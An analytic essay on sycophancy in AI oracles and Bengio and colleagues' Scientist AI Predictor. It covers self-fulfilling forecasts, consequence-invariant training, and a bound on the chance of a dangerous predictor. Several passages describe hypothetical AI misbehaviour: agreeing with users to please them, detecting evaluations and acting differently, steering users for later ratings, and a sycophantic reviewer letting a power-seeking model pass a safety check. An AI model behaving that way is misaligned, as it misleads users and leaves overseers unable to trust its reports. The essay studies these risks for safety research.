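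Sometimes any of several forecasts would be accurate if announced. Rubi and Johannes give the example of a trusted oracle whose stock-market forecasts lead people to buy or sell. Suppose that announcing an 80% chance of a rise makes the chance 80%, and announcing 30% makes it 30%. Both forecasts are accurate, but under a logarithmic score the first scores −0.50 on average and the second −0.61. An oracle that maximises its score would choose the first, because it makes the outcome more predictable. One that only reports its honest estimate has no reason to prefer either, so something else has to determine which it gives.

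A counterfactual oracle seems to avoid this by forecasting a world in which nobody reads its answer. Rubi and Johannes show how two such oracles can recreate the problem if each forecasts a world in which its own answer stays hidden but people read the other's. In the profit example, if one oracle forecasts 6, the other should forecast 7.8, which should lead the first to forecast 8.88, and the two forecasts match only at 10.5. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the safest oracle would ignore every effect of its answers, but that nobody yet knows how to train one reliably.

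Sycophancy can also produce self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a user says that a friend would never accept an apology, and the assistant agrees. The user doesn't apologise and the quarrel continues, so the prediction looks correct. This is plausible because people who talked to an approving AI were less willing to repair a relationship than those who talked to a disapproving one. Comparing an assistant's predictions with outcomes would therefore miss some of its sycophancy.

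### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the nonprofit LawZero, wants to prevent an oracle from acquiring goals during training. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give sycophancy as a current example of AI behaving in ways people don't intend. They attribute such problems to "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. They think models pick it up from imitating people and from being trained for approval.

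The Predictor, the central part of a system called Scientist AI, gives the probability that a statement is true. Training moves it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with a broad range of explanations of the world and updating them on a fixed dataset by Bayes' rule.

The dataset distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X". The litterer's post would enter it as a record that he wrote certain words on a certain date. The Predictor has to use everything else it has learned to infer whether what he wrote is true.

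Suppose an oracle gives an 80% probability that the park expects visitors to take their rubbish home, then reads a litterer's complaint about missing bins. If litterers complain equally often in parks with and without such a rule, the complaint is not evidence either way, and the probability stays at 80%. If 30% of litterers complain where the rule exists and 40% where it doesn't, the odds fall from 4:1 to 3:1 and the probability falls to 75%. The oracle uses the complaint only as evidence, so the litterer's pleasure or annoyance at the answer doesn't affect the calculation.

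This addresses the kind of sycophancy in which a model gives a user's claim too much weight. Bengio and colleagues also don't start from a pretrained language model, so the Predictor would not inherit such a model's tendency to agree. It is less clear what the litterer could learn from the Predictor about right and wrong. For contested moral claims, the dataset records who said what, and Bengio and colleagues don't promise convergence on moral truth.

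The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that how an answer affects the world never changes its score. This rules out rewarding a predictor because users liked the result, or choosing between saved versions by how well they did after release. The Predictor can still forecast an answer's effects if someone asks. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, separate code chooses between them by rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm.

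Bengio and colleagues make the requirement precise by imagining future events relabelled in ways that the starting assumptions cannot distinguish. Training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down one step at a time. When the predictor announces a probability between 25% and 75% for an upward step, that becomes the real probability. Swapping up and down must make no difference. A predictor that passes this test can't drive the number towards 5 from both sides, because its mirror image would drive it towards −5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could drive the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

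A sycophantic pattern passes the same test. Suppose the number represents a user's opinion, with zero meaning undecided. A predictor that announces 60% when the number is above zero and 40% when it is below pushes users further towards the side they are already on, and so does its mirror image. Its predictions are also accurate, because announcing them makes them true. Other symmetries in the full definition may exclude this pattern, but the example shows that a predictor can push each user in a consistent direction without being biased towards one outcome.

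### How rare a harmful pattern would be

Even training with no reward for harmful effects might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues assume that a guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm to withhold risky answers. They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen limit. They then group predictors by their loss, which measures how far they are from the Bayesian posterior, and derive the bound

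chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the networks are still random, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, so the main question is whether R and C are both small.

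One illustration of R is a hypothetical Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To seriously harm many healthy users, it would have to wrongly approve a long series of replies, for example 100 for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make each error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that the figures are only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

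In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) makes the same point with the board game Go. If only one move in a hundred is good, a player choosing at random has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of making a hundred good moves in a row.

C should be small if nothing in training rewards the harmful pattern, but approval training can reward it on prompt after prompt. In the litter example, approval training raised the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 54%. If an assistant answers a hundred such questions independently, the chance that it agrees every time rises from about 10⁻⁵² to 10⁻²⁷, a factor of roughly 10²⁵. This is only an analogy, because C and R refer to predictors and not to series of answers, but it shows that a modest reward on each question can greatly favour a pattern across many questions, even if no answer depends on the others.

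The rarity argument also works better for plans than for habits. Winning at Go takes a different move in each position, and no short rule gives them all. But "approve any reply that sounds warm" is a short rule, and it might produce all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example. If one random predictor in a thousand followed it, the share of dangerous predictors would be about one in a thousand instead of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues note in general terms that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors coincide with very common ways of being wrong.

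Protection against a simple bias therefore comes mostly from accuracy. A habit that causes thousands of errors should also raise the loss, which gives training a reason to remove it. But the claims about accuracy hold only with enough data and computing power, and the case for the Predictor as a whole depends on further assumptions:

- The dataset must be informative, and nobody must have selected it to steer the result.
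- The system must learn that "X is true" means something different from "people say X". Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that labels the data must do, but have not produced a complete algorithm for it.
- The safety argument, though not the claims about accuracy, also needs the guardrail to be safe over a whole period of use when it works from the ideal posterior. Many acceptable answers could still add up to harm.

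The theorem doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes that don't form a coordinated pattern. Finding many dangerous predictors at the same loss would disprove the claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

One objection is that a network could develop a hidden aim while giving sensible explanations. Bengio and colleagues reply that the aim would either appear in the explanations, which the system must write in ordinary language, or cause a coordinated pattern of errors that the loss penalises. They concede that a network may be unable to put some of what it represents into words.

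Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, reports that other critics expect the approach to be less solid in practice than in theory, and to arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls, so that safety doesn't depend on the Predictor alone.

### When a habit is as dangerous as a plan

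An unplanned distortion could do as much harm as a planned one because the same model advises so many people. Wiblin writes that hundreds of millions of people already consult AI about personal matters such as therapy, political opinions and how to treat others. When human advisers make different mistakes, a second opinion often helps. If nine independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If the nine are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

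This gets worse if people who rely on the assistant ask fewer others who would disagree. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that very weak manipulative oracles already exist in the form of news services that reinforce their users' views, so they don't reserve the word "manipulative" for systems that plan.

The most serious effect may be on the people who are supposed to keep AI under control. An oracle's main safeguard is its readers, who increasingly use AI to help them judge other AI systems. Wiblin expects companies to automate AI research and be reassured that an AI monitoring itself "didn't flag anything". Suppose a company hopes that its new model is safe and asks a sycophantic oracle to review the evidence. The oracle's bias towards the answer the company hopes for then lets a power-seeking model pass the review, which removes a defence against losing control of that model.

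This is a strong argument against treating sycophancy as a minor flaw in an oracle. But a badly calibrated instrument could cause the same accident, and nobody would say it had a goal. The argument supports the fifth premise only if a safe oracle must give reliable answers as well as not seek power.

### What a habit does not do

A habit of agreeing doesn't give an oracle a reason to preserve itself. If a developer plans to replace a sycophantic oracle, it gains nothing by objecting, and it will probably support the plan if the developer seems keen. It also has no use for more computers, money or influence. In the same talk, Bengio describes agency as a matter of degree and reserves the high, dangerous degrees for systems that achieve their goals despite adversaries. By that standard sycophancy is a weak kind of agency, because a sycophantic oracle pushes people towards what they already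 think and backs down when they resist.

A sycophantic habit also involves no deliberate concealment. If researchers give a model the same question with opposite hints, a simple habit will show up each time. But Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect evaluations and change their behaviour. A model could also have learned, without any plan, to be less agreeable in conversations that look like tests, and this could spoil the test.

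Finally, developers can correct a habit like sycophancy with better data, by changing what raters reward or adding examples of polite disagreement. They can also return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did within days of releasing its sycophantic update. The sycophantic model does nothing to stop them. Correction is difficult because people may like the flattery, fail to notice it, or remove one form of it and leave another.

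These differences seem large enough to reject the fifth premise as a claim about loss of control. A steady tendency to agree doesn't give an oracle a reason to escape or the persistence to try. The premise is much stronger as a claim about distortion, because people can't safely rely on an oracle that tells them what they hope to hear. Advocates of oracles therefore need a system that answers accurately and doesn't seek power, and limiting it to answering questions guarantees neither.

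### How distortion could become loss of control

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes flattery, deception and resistance to shutdown as possible results of the same training pressure. The underlying paper is theoretical and doesn't track a model as it moves from flattery to deception or resistance to shutdown, but some developer choices would make that change more likely.

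The clearest risk is retraining an oracle on its own users' feedback. If the oracle's answers change what users believe, and those beliefs affect their ratings, training can favour answers for their effects on belief. Bengio and colleagues say their safety argument would not cover a Predictor trained on such feedback. They would allow developers to add later events to the dataset for a future version, but only as facts for it to explain. For example, the dataset could include a record that a user ended a friendship after an answer, as evidence about people. Using that user's thumbs-up as a training reward would instead make similar answers more common.

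This kind of retraining quickly made models harmful in the experiment with simulated users. Ratings from real users after weeks of use would reveal more about an assistant's lasting effects. Keeping whichever version brings users back most often would create a similar pressure without any ratings.

Scoring many answers together is another risk. An oracle rewarded for a whole month of conversations could gain by giving a worse answer today if that leads to better-rated conversations later. Rubi and Johannes describe a version of this problem for accuracy, where an oracle steers people towards easier questions. One commenter on their post says RLHF introduces this kind of concern for the future. This seems more likely if the score covers a long relationship than if raters judge each answer separately. Memory between conversations would make a long-term strategy easier to carry out, and Bengio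 and colleagues rule out such memory for the Predictor.

Developers might also turn an oracle into an agent. In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio explains that a program can query an honest predictor for the probability that each possible action will achieve a goal, then take the most promising one. He believes that a modified form of training could make such an agent safe. If the predictor is sycophantic, however, the program would act on distorted estimates. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and the user's favourite, plan B, has a 40% chance. If sycophancy adds 0.5 to the log-odds of plan B, its predicted chance rises to 52%, and the program carries out the worse plan before anyone can question the estimate.
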